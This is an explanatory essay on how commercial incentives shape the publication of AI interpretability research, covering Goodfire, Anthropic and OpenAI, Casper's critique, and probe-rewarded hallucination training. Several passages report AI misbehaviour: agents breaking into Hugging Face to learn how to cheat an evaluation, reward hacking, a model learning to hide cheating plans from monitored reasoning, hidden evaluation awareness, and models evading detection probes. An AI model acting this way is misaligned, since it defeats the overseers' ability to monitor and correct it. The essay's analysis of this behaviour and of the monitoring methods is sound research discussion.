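# Reporting standards and commercial incentives in AI interpretability research

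## Interpretability research and the companies that sell it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on enormous amounts of text. Engineers choose the training method but don't write the weights themselves, and reading billions of them reveals almost nothing about why the model gave one answer and not another. Interpretability researchers therefore record what happens inside the network while it runs and look for structure. "Mechanistic" interpretability is more ambitious and seeks the actual steps of computation that lead from a question to an answer.

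Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability software, reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026, and the companies that build the largest AI models have their own interpretability teams. These companies publish much of their research on their own websites without peer review, in which independent experts check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. As a result, people who want to know how AI models work often rely on companies that have products to sell.

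### The methods in one example

Suppose a researcher wants a detector of false statements. She writes 2,000 short sentences, half of them true ("Lyon is in France") and half false ("Lyon is in Peru"), and feeds them to a language model. At each layer of the network the model computes a list of numbers, its activations. She picks one layer and saves the list for every sentence: 4,096 numbers each, say, which she calls *h*. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

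The quickest thing to build from these lists is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. The simplest kind learns one weight per number and computes the score *w·h* + *b*, where a high score means "probably false". She fits *w* and *b* on 1,500 of the sentences and tests the probe on the other 500. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false sentence scores above a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gets 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and her probe gets 0.95.

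A probe finds only what its builder went looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find out what else is there. It is a second network, which turns *h* into a much longer list *f*, perhaps 50,000 entries with nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from the few that are left:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

Training penalises the error in the rebuilt list and the total size of the entries in *f*. The size penalty pushes most entries to zero. Each *d* is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call it a feature when it seems to stand for a single concept. After training, the researcher, or quite often another language model, reads the sentences on which entry 8,113 is large and labels it "false claims about geography". That label is a guess about what the entry tracks, and it can be wrong even when the SAE rebuilds the activations very well.

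Researchers can test the guess by steering, which means changing the model's behaviour by altering its activations. They add a multiple of the direction while the model is writing, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αd*, and check whether the model starts to place Lyon in Peru. If it does, the direction has some causal influence on what the model writes. With a large enough *α* the model may also produce gibberish, so the outputs need grading, often by another language model (an LLM judge).

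None of this yet explains how the model tells true from false. For that the researcher would need a circuit, a subset of the model's parts that carries out the behaviour: some parts that retrieve Lyon's country, others that compare it with the country in the sentence. She can test a proposed circuit by ablation, removing parts and watching whether the behaviour disappears. (Researchers also ablate methods, dropping one ingredient to see how much of the result depended on it.)

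Whether 0.95 is a good score depends on how well a baseline does, meaning a simpler or standard method given the same task. She could ask the model whether each sentence is true, or train a classifier on the words of the sentences without using the model at all. If the word classifier gets 0.94, the probe adds very little accuracy. It might still be worth having because it reuses numbers the model computes anyway, and so takes little extra compute.

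A null control is the same analysis run where there is nothing to find. She could repeat the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights, which has never learned any geography. If the probe scores 0.85 there, the wording alone is enough to separate true sentences from false ones. Perhaps she drew the wrong countries from a short list, so that "Peru" nearly always means a false sentence, and even an untrained network preserves information about which words it received. She could also shuffle the true and false labels at random before training, which should lower the test score to about 0.5. If the score stays well above that, there is a mistake in her procedure.

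Commercial detectors use the same methods. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that scores its work instead of doing the work. An October 2025 entry on Goodfire's research page describes "SAE probes", which combine two of the methods, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes. The Japanese internet company Rakuten deployed them to find personal information in text.

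### Who publishes

Some companies that publish interpretability research also sell related tools. Goodfire is the largest example here. Martian sells a router that sends each query to the language model expected to handle it best, and says the router grew out of interpretability research. For such a company, a paper showing that a method works is also evidence that the product works.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are in a different position because they sell the models themselves. All three have published interpretability research on their own models. Their researchers can study unreleased models and private training data, which outsiders ordinarily can't, and anything they discover about the internals of Claude or Gemini concerns their employer's own product.

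Universities and nonprofits mostly work on models whose weights anyone can download. The nonprofit Ai2 releases the weights of its Olmo models along with the training data, training recipes and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). Academic researchers usually have no product that depends on their results, though their careers and grants do.

People and money often move between interpretability companies, AI labs and universities. Goodfire says its staff includes "professors on leave", and Leon Bergen, a main author of its work on Olmo, is also an associate professor at UC San Diego. The company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Lee Sharkey, also at Goodfire, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models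 for deceptive behaviour and has its own monitoring tool to promote. The field is so small that it may be hard to find a reviewer with no connection to a paper's authors.

### Goodfire's investors, products and customers

Goodfire started in 2024. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, had previously run a software company, and that company's head of AI, Dan Balsam, joined Ho and McGrath as a co-founder. Much of Goodfire's early financial history comes from *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), published by Menlo Ventures, an investor in the company. Menlo first invested at the seed stage, alongside Lightspeed Venture Partners. It used the Anthology Fund, which it leads jointly with Anthropic, so Anthropic had a connection to Goodfire almost from the beginning.

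On 17 April 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* named Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic among the participants. According to Menlo, this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Menlo's Deedy Das joined Goodfire's board. In the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. His opinion was informed, since Anthropic employs many of the field's best-known researchers, but his company also had a financial stake in Goodfire.

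B Capital led Goodfire's next funding round, a $150 million investment at a $1.25 billion valuation, on 5 February 2026. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt, Menlo, Lightspeed and several more funds among the other investors. Anthropic is not named, but the list ends with "and others". The same announcement also makes research claims, including a large reduction in a language model's false statements.

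Goodfire's main product at the time of the 2025 round was Ember, a platform that let customers inspect and adjust the features inside a model. By February 2026 the company was describing a "model design environment", which it uses for its own research and also deploys with customers. A research experiment that succeeds in this environment therefore also demonstrates the product. By May Goodfire had named the platform Silico. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* offered early access to companies that train or fine-tune their own models, and advertised an agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments by itself. The analyst firm Verdantix lists a macOS download of Silico for individual researchers and an enterprise version that runs on a customer's own infrastructure, along with some consulting.

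As for who uses all this, Rakuten is the clearest case of a deployment in a running commercial service. The other named organisations are mostly scientific:

- Arc Institute, whose model Evo 2 works on DNA sequences
- Prima Mente, which built a model of epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA) that Goodfire searched for signs of Alzheimer's disease
- Mayo Clinic
- Radical AI, a materials science company, from July 2025

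Microsoft also appears in the February 2026 announcement. Goodfire generally calls these organisations partners, which could mean paying customers, scientific collaborators or both.

### The dealings with OpenAI

Goodfire opened its September post on reward hacking with an incident from July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

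By then OpenAI had been in contact with the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. A companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, said that the talks were about an acquisition or a partnership and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned the acquisition down because it thought it could be more valuable some other way.

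A research arrangement did follow. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from the inside. (METR and Transluce are nonprofits that test AI systems.) Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs with Goodfire's platform. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the "primary audience" for the findings is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on.

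OpenAI presents all four organisations as independent evaluators. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's portion looked "a lot like" contract work, but he welcomed it because OpenAI would get more help with interpretability. Comparison with the other assessors gives his remark some support. METR sets its own priorities within the training run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. Apollo will publish two reports that cover its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions under which it worked, and treats that right as essential. Goodfire's role as quoted is closer to that of an engineering team with permission to publish. Such work can be useful,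 but it is not an audit, and readers should probably not treat a Goodfire report from inside OpenAI as one.

The programme as a whole drew criticism for its limits. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who are not pre-approved.

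### Where results appear and who checks them

A company's own research page is the fastest outlet. Goodfire listed 36 items there between September 2024 and June 2026, half of them from 2026, under the headings "applied" and "fundamental" research. Some are links to papers hosted elsewhere. The only people who check a post before it goes up are its authors, their colleagues and anyone else the company asks. Goodfire also presents its research alongside its sales material. The menu above the reward-hacking post has links to the product and pricing and a button to request a demo, and all 18 authors' names link to Goodfire's own site.

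The same post links to a full paper on arXiv, a free server where researchers share papers before peer review or instead of it. ArXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic and has the form of a scholarly paper, but not whether its results are right. A preprint usually gives far more detail than a blog post, so outsiders can examine it properly, but only once it is public.

Conferences and journals recruit other researchers to read a paper and recommend whether to accept it. Reviewers can ask for a missing baseline or reject the paper, though they generally work from the manuscript and seldom rerun the experiments. Peer review takes time. Goodfire posted its interpretation of Evo 2 in February 2025, and by the following spring its home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, listed the work as published in Nature. The company uses the Nature result there as a selling point,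 next to results from its own blog.

Customer and partner stories are presumably checked by the two organisations that appear in them. In September 2026, Ai2 published one about Goodfire's use of Olmo. Goodfire had traced part of a safety problem, an increased willingness to comply with harmful requests, back to individual examples in Ai2's training data. The story lets Ai2 show why open data is useful, and it gives Goodfire's method favourable coverage on a nonprofit's website, with quotations from two of the paper's authors. The underlying claims are still easier to check than most, because anyone can download the same data and checkpoints.

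Funding announcements and press releases get the least scientific scrutiny. The company writes them, and investors and partners approve their own quotations. A company can also use them to announce results before it publishes the research. Goodfire reported its result on reducing false statements in its February 2026 funding announcement, six days before the corresponding entry appeared on its research page.

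### What a company gains by publishing or withholding

A company that sells interpretability tools gains most from publishing a success on a problem customers have, such as a detector that catches bad behaviour cheaply or a discovery extracted from a scientific model. Basic research with no obvious buyer also helps, because it attracts scientists the company wants to hire. Free tools help too. In January 2025 Goodfire released SAEs for two of Meta's Llama models, which let outside researchers try the company's methods on models they already used.

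A company that sells interpretability gains by not reporting a customer project that went nowhere, a simple baseline that matched its product, or a random-weight control that scored high enough to cast doubt on the method. It also has ordinary reasons for silence, such as a customer's confidential data or a training recipe that a competitor could copy. Its incentives are mixed when findings count against its own methods. In May 2026, Goodfire posted *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, about seven months after announcing the SAE probes at Rakuten. A company can expose the weakness of one technique without losing much business if it has another to offer, and it gains some credibility by doing so.

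A model developer benefits from publishing results that suggest it understands its models and can catch them misbehaving, because customers and regulators like to hear this. Publishing signs of deception in a model already on sale, or anything that reveals how the model was built, would hurt its business. Developers also have a safety reason for some secrecy, because a detailed description of a monitor can help someone evade it.

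Goodfire's work inside OpenAI is subject to both sets of incentives. A published success on one of the world's leading models would be about the best advertisement an interpretability company could have, but publishing a finding that OpenAI would rather keep private could jeopardize the access Goodfire needs to produce such successes.

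## Three views of research published by companies

Few people in the field would deny that these incentives exist, but they disagree about how much harm the incentives do. Some researchers think fast, informal publication by companies serves the field well, because companies can run experiments that nobody else can and readers can judge the results themselves. Others think that money and reputation distort what companies report. A third possible view is that universities report interpretability research about as badly as companies do, so everyone should follow the same rules.

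### The case for fast, informal publication

Much of this case rests on companies having resources that outsiders lack. In May 2024 Anthropic published a study of SAEs it had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was then selling. Outsiders couldn't have run the experiment because they didn't have the weights. Training SAEs at scale is expensive even when a model's weights are public. Gemma Scope, a free set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, took over a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Renting that much computing would cost an academic group something like $200,000 or more. If companies published only what they had polished for a journal, outsiders would hear about such experiments much later, or never.

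Informal publication also lets people build on each other's work quickly. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A post on the forum LessWrong then described an improvement, the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined it with improvements of their own and released the code, the finished lenses and a web demo. They ask readers at the start to treat the update like a colleague's remarks "at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". Readers who take that request seriously have little to complain about, but problems arise when a preliminary result reaches people who never saw the request.

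In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), the Anthropic researchers Olah and Jermyn go further and argue that conventional standards of rigour can mislead a field as young as interpretability. They point out that a mature science can test hypotheses against one another because it has already narrowed down the candidates. Interpretability hasn't reached that stage, and researchers still argue about whether "features" are the right way to think about a model. A nineteenth-century physicist who listed possible explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and carefully testing the listed explanations wouldn't have helped.

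Olah and Jermyn especially criticize papers that define a metric, assume it captures some property of interest, and then measure it carefully. They call this cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's phrase for research that copies the outward forms of science. Their own team had made a similar mistake. A variation on SAE training looked promising to the team based on summary statistics, and they discovered the error only when they looked at the features themselves.

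Olah and Jermyn distinguish real qualitative findings from flukes by looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex for noise or the measuring instrument to have produced. They write that such findings hold up "even if they're cherry picked". Their example is Robert Hooke, who saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century. Hooke might have looked at hundreds of dull things first without reporting them, and the cells would still have been there.

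That is right about claims that something exists, since one well-chosen example can settle them. But a customer choosing an interpretability tool mostly needs to know how common the thing is and whether the method that found it works better than another method, and one example can't show either. Olah and Jermyn also concede that qualitative researchers fool themselves very easily. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, can look beautifully structured when most of the structure comes from the image itself.

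Academic researchers also worry that without standard tests, people will still read a famous company's lab notes, but everyone else will struggle to get attention. A benchmark gives an unknown group with an odd idea some way to get noticed.

### Potts's answer to the sceptics

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the whole field against six common objections. Christopher Potts, a professor of linguistics at Stanford, wrote it in August 2025 for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. Atticus Geiger, one of four colleagues he thanks for comments, was an author of Goodfire's reward-hacking post a year later.

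Some sceptics think the best models will always be too complex to explain. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on explaining. Others cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods given more computing power eventually beat systems designed around human knowledge. Potts's counterexample is the way language models represent word order. Researchers studied why the original scheme failed on long inputs and designed schemes that worked better. He thinks scaling up the original would not have been enough.

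Potts says that interpretability has improved models, and gives examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of tracing a network's decisions to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better state space models, an alternative to the standard language-model architecture. Of his examples, this one probably best supports the case for company publication, because Anthropic researchers described induction heads on the company's own website and academic researchers used the idea.

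Potts concedes that in August 2025 he had no success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had traced the problem to a circuit or to particular activations. Potts writes that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, with interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

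His definition of interpretability shifts slightly. When he counts improvements, he includes the informal analysis engineers do to find out how a network learns and behaves. In the GPT-4o case, he says free-form analysis found the root causes but doesn't credit interpretability. Counting such analysis as interpretability would mean the field already had something close to a safety success, while excluding it would shorten his list of improvements.

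Potts wants the field to continue in its "creative, chaotic way", with deeper theory, more work on problems people care about and more concrete improvements to models. But he is defending the field as a whole, and his advice to proceed claim by claim is equally useful to critics and admirers of company research.

### Admissions and omissions

Companies sometimes announce that their methods have fallen short. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models and towards problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main aim of Anthropic's team had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete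 account proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The change was partly a response to the models themselves. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Claude had also attacked real computer systems, and Anthropic needed to find out why. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That admission runs against Anthropic's commercial interest and deserves some weight, although Anthropic, like Goodfire when it criticised SAEs, had another method to offer.

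Goodfire has been unusually frank about what it leaves out of its published research. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded shortly after the February 2026 funding round, host Nathan Labenz asked Balsam and McGrath how they balance the business against the company's public mission. Balsam said Goodfire wants to develop its methods in public as far as it can, and will share more as it becomes confident in the results.

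McGrath gave two reasons for withholding some research on "intentional design", Goodfire's name for using interpretability to control what a model learns in training. The first was that the technique might turn out to be dangerous, for example if models learned to hide from the tools that inspect them. If a company discovers this only at the last step, it can't take back the earlier steps it has already published. The second reason was commercial. McGrath said the two together made Goodfire "more cagey than is natural or comfortable for me as a scientist".

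The commercial reason is the money at stake. Balsam said that Goodfire's deals start in the seven figures, and Labenz remarked that some AI secrets would fit into three sentences and be worth tens of millions of dollars. Publicity is also valuable, since a couple of Goodfire's customers first heard of the company when the same two men appeared on the podcast in 2024.

Waiting until one is confident in a result before publishing it is good practice, but across a whole research programme it skews the record towards experiments that worked, because researchers are more likely to become confident in those. Labenz cited an OpenAI paper that was valuable mainly as a warning. OpenAI had punished a model when its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat, and the model eventually learned to cheat without writing down the plan. If OpenAI had not published this, other developers might have run into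 the same problem.

Some people in AI safety would like companies to publish less interpretability research, because understanding models better could help someone build more powerful ones. Others see no special risk of that. Either way, an outsider who learns that a company has withheld a result "for safety" cannot tell whether the company would have withheld it anyway for business reasons.

Balsam answers that customers keep the company honest. A company finds out whether a technique works by selling it, and Goodfire sells monitors for running models, so a training method that taught models to evade monitoring would damage the company's own product. This is a decent check on whether the product works but a weaker one on whether the published explanation is correct, and outsiders rarely learn how a customer's project went.

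Informal publication worked fairly well for the method Goodfire discussed in most detail on the podcast, a way of reducing false statements by a language model. Goodfire published a detailed account and a viewer for the model's outputs, and McGrath said the team had searched for the worst errors and put them at the front. A couple of days later FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, published a study of similar training set-ups, including some in which the model did learn to evade the detector, so readers could compare the two almost at once. Both Goodfire executives also said nobody should use such techniques to align a leading model yet.

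### Casper's critique of Anthropic

In May 2024, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made one of the sharpest criticisms of companies' interpretability research. It concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which no longer dominate the field as they did then.

On 5 May 2024 Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. The paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May and by Casper's count did three of the ten. The third was a proof of concept for a useful type of task, which he credited because Anthropic had identified features relevant to safety. One of the seven it missed was finding and removing a harmful behaviour with a method competitive with others.

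He then scored the paper. Anything it did earned 1 − *p*, where *p* was the probability he had given, and anything it didn't do cost *p*. With three successes this comes to

score = 3 − (sum of all ten probabilities) = −0.74

so the ten probabilities must have added up to 3.74. Casper had expected between three and four successes and got three. Everything he thought more likely than not had happened, and nothing else had. The score is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond mild disappointment. His criticism has to stand on which experiments were missing.

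Casper called the experiments in the paper brilliant but objected that they were hand-picked illustrations and "streetlight demos", tests chosen because the method was likely to do well on them. The paper did not compare edits made with SAEs to other ways of changing a model's behaviour, such as fine-tuning. It made broad claims, for instance that SAEs "produce interpretable features for large models", and omitted earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which part of a network seems to represent a concept only because of the examples the researcher happened to inspect. Casper wrote that peer reviewers normally catch such problems, and that Anthropic didn't take part in peer review. Anthropic promoted the paper heavily, and a New York Times article appeared on the same day.

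This led Casper to suspect that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's interpretability programme better than practical safety work did. By "safety washing" he meant research that wins a company credit for safety with the public and governments without making its models safer. He presented this as a growing concern and didn't claim to have shown it.

The distortion he described can occur without anyone being dishonest. Some outside commentators suggest that members of Anthropic's interpretability team naturally want to produce work that excites their colleagues. Others reply that the team probably chooses its own directions and that the company influences it mainly through hiring and culture, but both sides are guessing. The money involved has clearly changed since 2024. The OpenAI acquisition talks that The Information reported suggest that interpretability research can now affect what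 a company is worth to a buyer.

### Replies to Casper, and what Anthropic did next

One exchange in the comments under Casper's post concerned a policy paper in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, the inability to see the logic behind a model's conclusions. Casper thought the way Anthropic presented its research had contributed to this claim. Commenters blamed Andreessen Horowitz. They quoted Olah, who had just told the New York Times that many challenges lay ahead but "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock".

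Casper called these points basically fair and agreed that Anthropic's researchers were good at listing remaining work. He still thought their bolder claims contributed to the misconception, and that scientists should write defensively when opponents of regulation are likely to quote them. The commenters were surely right that Andreessen Horowitz was responsible for its sentence. But Olah's remark contains both a caveat and a large claim, and people probably remember the claim better.

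Another commenter defended the paper's main result, arguing that SAEs might well have stopped working on a large model and that only a company could find out, whereas independent researchers could do some of the other tests later. The commenter would lean further towards Casper's view if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on testing the approach's robustness.

A third asked whether steering didn't count as a practical task. Anthropic had, famously, amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude brought the bridge into everything. Casper wanted researchers to fix a list of edits in advance, try to make them with an SAE, and compare the outcome with fine-tuning and other standard methods. He granted that a fair comparison would be awkward, since an SAE needs so much computing before anyone can use it. This part of the critique has lasted best, and other researchers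 later built benchmarks for such comparisons. (One commenter also argued that hype is useful because it attracts sharp criticism, for which the thread itself was some evidence.)

Anthropic has since published much of what Casper found missing. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a competitor, praised Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5. He counted it among the case studies that had shaped his thinking.

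Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller answer in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained a pair of language models, one that turns a list of activations into a written description and another that tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The pair scores better the closer the rebuilt list is to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original. The training does not reward the description for being true or readable, and the researchers had to test separately whether it was informative.

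Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The audit found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output, and the team checked them with independent methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents that used the method beat the baselines. The team released its training code and trained versions for open models.

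This meets Casper's demand for a practical task with a baseline, at least for finding problems. The benchmark doesn't cover removing them, which his list also asked for, and this method's success does nothing to vindicate the SAEs he was criticising. Outsiders can try the tool on open models but can't repeat the audit of Opus 4.6. Still, Anthropic now uses interpretability to audit models before release, investigate real incidents and monitor models in use, so "safety washing" is a poor description of that work, even if it fits the 2024 paper.

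The complaint about peer review has weakened less. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) went through review at the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research. Three of its authors worked at Anthropic, and Casper was another author. But a company can comfortably submit a joint survey of what the field doesn't yet know, and the work on Opus 4.6 appeared on Anthropic's own site.

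### The case for rules that bind everyone

Casper's own reading list makes it hard to blame companies for all of this. He cited six works to show that people had long asked for useful, competitive interpretability, and the earliest is from 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. Goodfire is younger still. Casper also thought the Claude 3 Sonnet paper resembled much of the earlier high-profile research in mechanistic interpretability. Olah and Jermyn, writing from inside a company, criticize as cargo-cult science papers with line plots and standard deviations, which are normal in academic machine learning.

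Academics also have reasons to report selectively. A paper showing that a new method works is easier to publish than one in which a random-weight control did nearly as well, and doctoral students need publications. A disclosure that an author owns shares in Goodfire should make readers more careful, but it doesn't supply the missing control. If readers need the control, it makes little sense to ask only company authors for it.

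Deciding who counts as a company author is also a practical problem. The open-problems survey had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and several nonprofits. Its first author, Sharkey, has since moved from Apollo Research to Goodfire. A standard based on an author's employer could apply differently to the same researcher after a job change.

Defenders of informal research can object that any rules written today would lock in measurements that nobody properly understands. This is a good argument against compulsory metrics, but a weak one against asking authors how many examples they looked at before choosing the ones in the paper, or which simpler methods they tried. Hooke could still have reported his discovery of cells if he had also had to mention the hundreds of uninteresting specimens.

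A better objection from people who distrust companies is that equal rules wouldn't have equal effects. If a university group reports a study of one of Ai2's open models poorly, outsiders can check it, but a company can follow every rule in a study of its private model and still be the only organisation able to repeat it. Reporting rules also don't cover work that nobody writes up, such as a failed customer project, and this may be where commercial interest has its largest effect. Costs would differ too, because repeating a probe on a random-weight model takes little extra computing, while training a second large SAE as a control could use up a small group's budget.

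### The questions that decide between them

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much error a young field should tolerate in exchange for speed. Much of the rest depends on facts that people can check. Showing that commercial interest caused faults in company research requires comparing that research with academic work, or with the same company's work where it had less to gain.

- Does the wording go further than the evidence? Companies often describe one result in a paper, a blog post and a funding announcement, so the experiment stays the same while the audience changes. If the claims grow as the audience gets closer to customers and investors, commercial interest is a likely reason. The title of Goodfire's September post has models that "know" they are reward hacking, while the summary underneath describes an internal signal that accompanies it.
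- Do the methods beat simple alternatives, and do they beat chance? Defenders of company research need its methods to do about as well in other people's tests as in the company's own. If academic methods fail the same tests equally often, the argument for general rules gets stronger.
- Can outsiders replicate the results? Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a method that Anthropic had published, so companies do check each other. Anthropic is also an investor in Goodfire, and a replication by someone with no stake in either company would carry more weight.
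- Does peer review help? Casper assumed that it would have caught the problems he saw. An audit of causal claims in interpretability research bears on this. If reviewed papers make the same mistakes as unreviewed ones, then a company that skips review is depriving its readers of less than he thought.
- Would reporting rules change anything? They could improve the papers that companies choose to publish and leave untouched the choice of what to publish. Authors can also satisfy a checklist with a weak baseline or a control that was never likely to cause trouble, so a rule would have to be specific enough to prevent this without prescribing a measurement that turns out to be wrong.

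## How results are worded in papers, sales pages and funding announcements

In its February 2026 funding announcement, Goodfire said that it had halved a language model's false statements and found a new class of blood markers for Alzheimer's disease. It has also described both results to researchers and customers, so readers can compare the wording. The comparison can show how wording changes between a paper and a sales page, but two results are too few to show how often that happens, at Goodfire or elsewhere.

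### How probe scores became training rewards

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning could in principle reduce hallucinations by giving each output a numerical reward and making highly rewarded outputs more likely. But setting the reward requires checking each claim, usually with a web search, and a training run takes millions of checks.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues replaced most of this fact-checking with probes in *Features as Rewards* (2026). All seven authors work at Goodfire. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights that anyone can download.

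1. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions in fields such as law, medicine and history, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and looked them up on the web. It checked each claim twice and set aside those on which its two verdicts differed. Of nearly 5 million claims, it found 23% unsupported.
2. The team showed Gemma each unsupported claim and asked it to maintain the claim, retract it or correct it. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing.
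3. The team trained four probes on Gemma's activations. Two of them monitor a text: one locates claims, and the other estimates the chance that a claim is false. Two reward probes estimate the chance that Gemini would accept a given correction or retraction.
4. Reinforcement learning began on a copy of Gemma. The copy wrote new answers, and the monitoring probes flagged claims with an estimated chance of at least 0.7 of being false. The copy then wrote 32 replies to each flagged claim, and the reward probes scored them.
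5. Training adjusted the copy's weights to make the better-scoring replies more likely. The team ran 360 such steps, with 32,768 replies in each.

The reward for a correction is simply *p*, the probe's estimate that Gemini would call the error fixed, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. A retraction earns

*r* = 0.65 × (*p* − *λ*)

with *p* − *λ* kept between the same limits. Retractions are easier to get right, so the factor of 0.65 makes even a perfect one worth less than a good correction. The penalty *λ* grows when the model retracts more than 40% of the time. The original Gemma also reads every reply, and an illegible one gets −0.2 while one too vague to be useful gets 0. If the 32 replies to a claim average 0.4, a reply that earns 0.9 counts as 0.5 better than expected, and training pushes the model towards it.

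To make it harder for the student model to learn to fool the probes, the team ran them on a frozen copy of the original Gemma while that copy processed the student's text. The student could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations. After training, the reward probes picked out good replies about equally well from the student's own activations, which is decent evidence that it hadn't learned to evade detection. Prasad and colleagues add that longer training might change this.

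The trained model still needs monitoring probes when someone uses it, to flag false claims as it writes. When the probes flag one, the system asks the model in a separate prompt how to handle it, inserts the reply into the answer, and lets the model continue from there. Goodfire calls this its probing harness. In one example the authors picked, the model credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles. The inserted reply began "actually, let me check that" and gave the right number, seven.

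### What makes up the 58%

The team tested the system on 999 questions held out of training and repeated the test with three random seeds. The headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, has three parts.

About 10 points of the reduction in false claims come from a change in the model itself. With the harness switched off, the original Gemma makes 17.5 false claims per answer and the trained model makes 15.8. Goodfire had trained the model only on its replies to flagged claims, so the improvement in its ordinary answers was a side effect.

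Inserting the replies into the text accounts for 35 points. Once an answer contains a correction, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, perhaps because it stops building on the error or because the corrections make it more careful in general. Answers with insertions also contain about 7% fewer claims overall.

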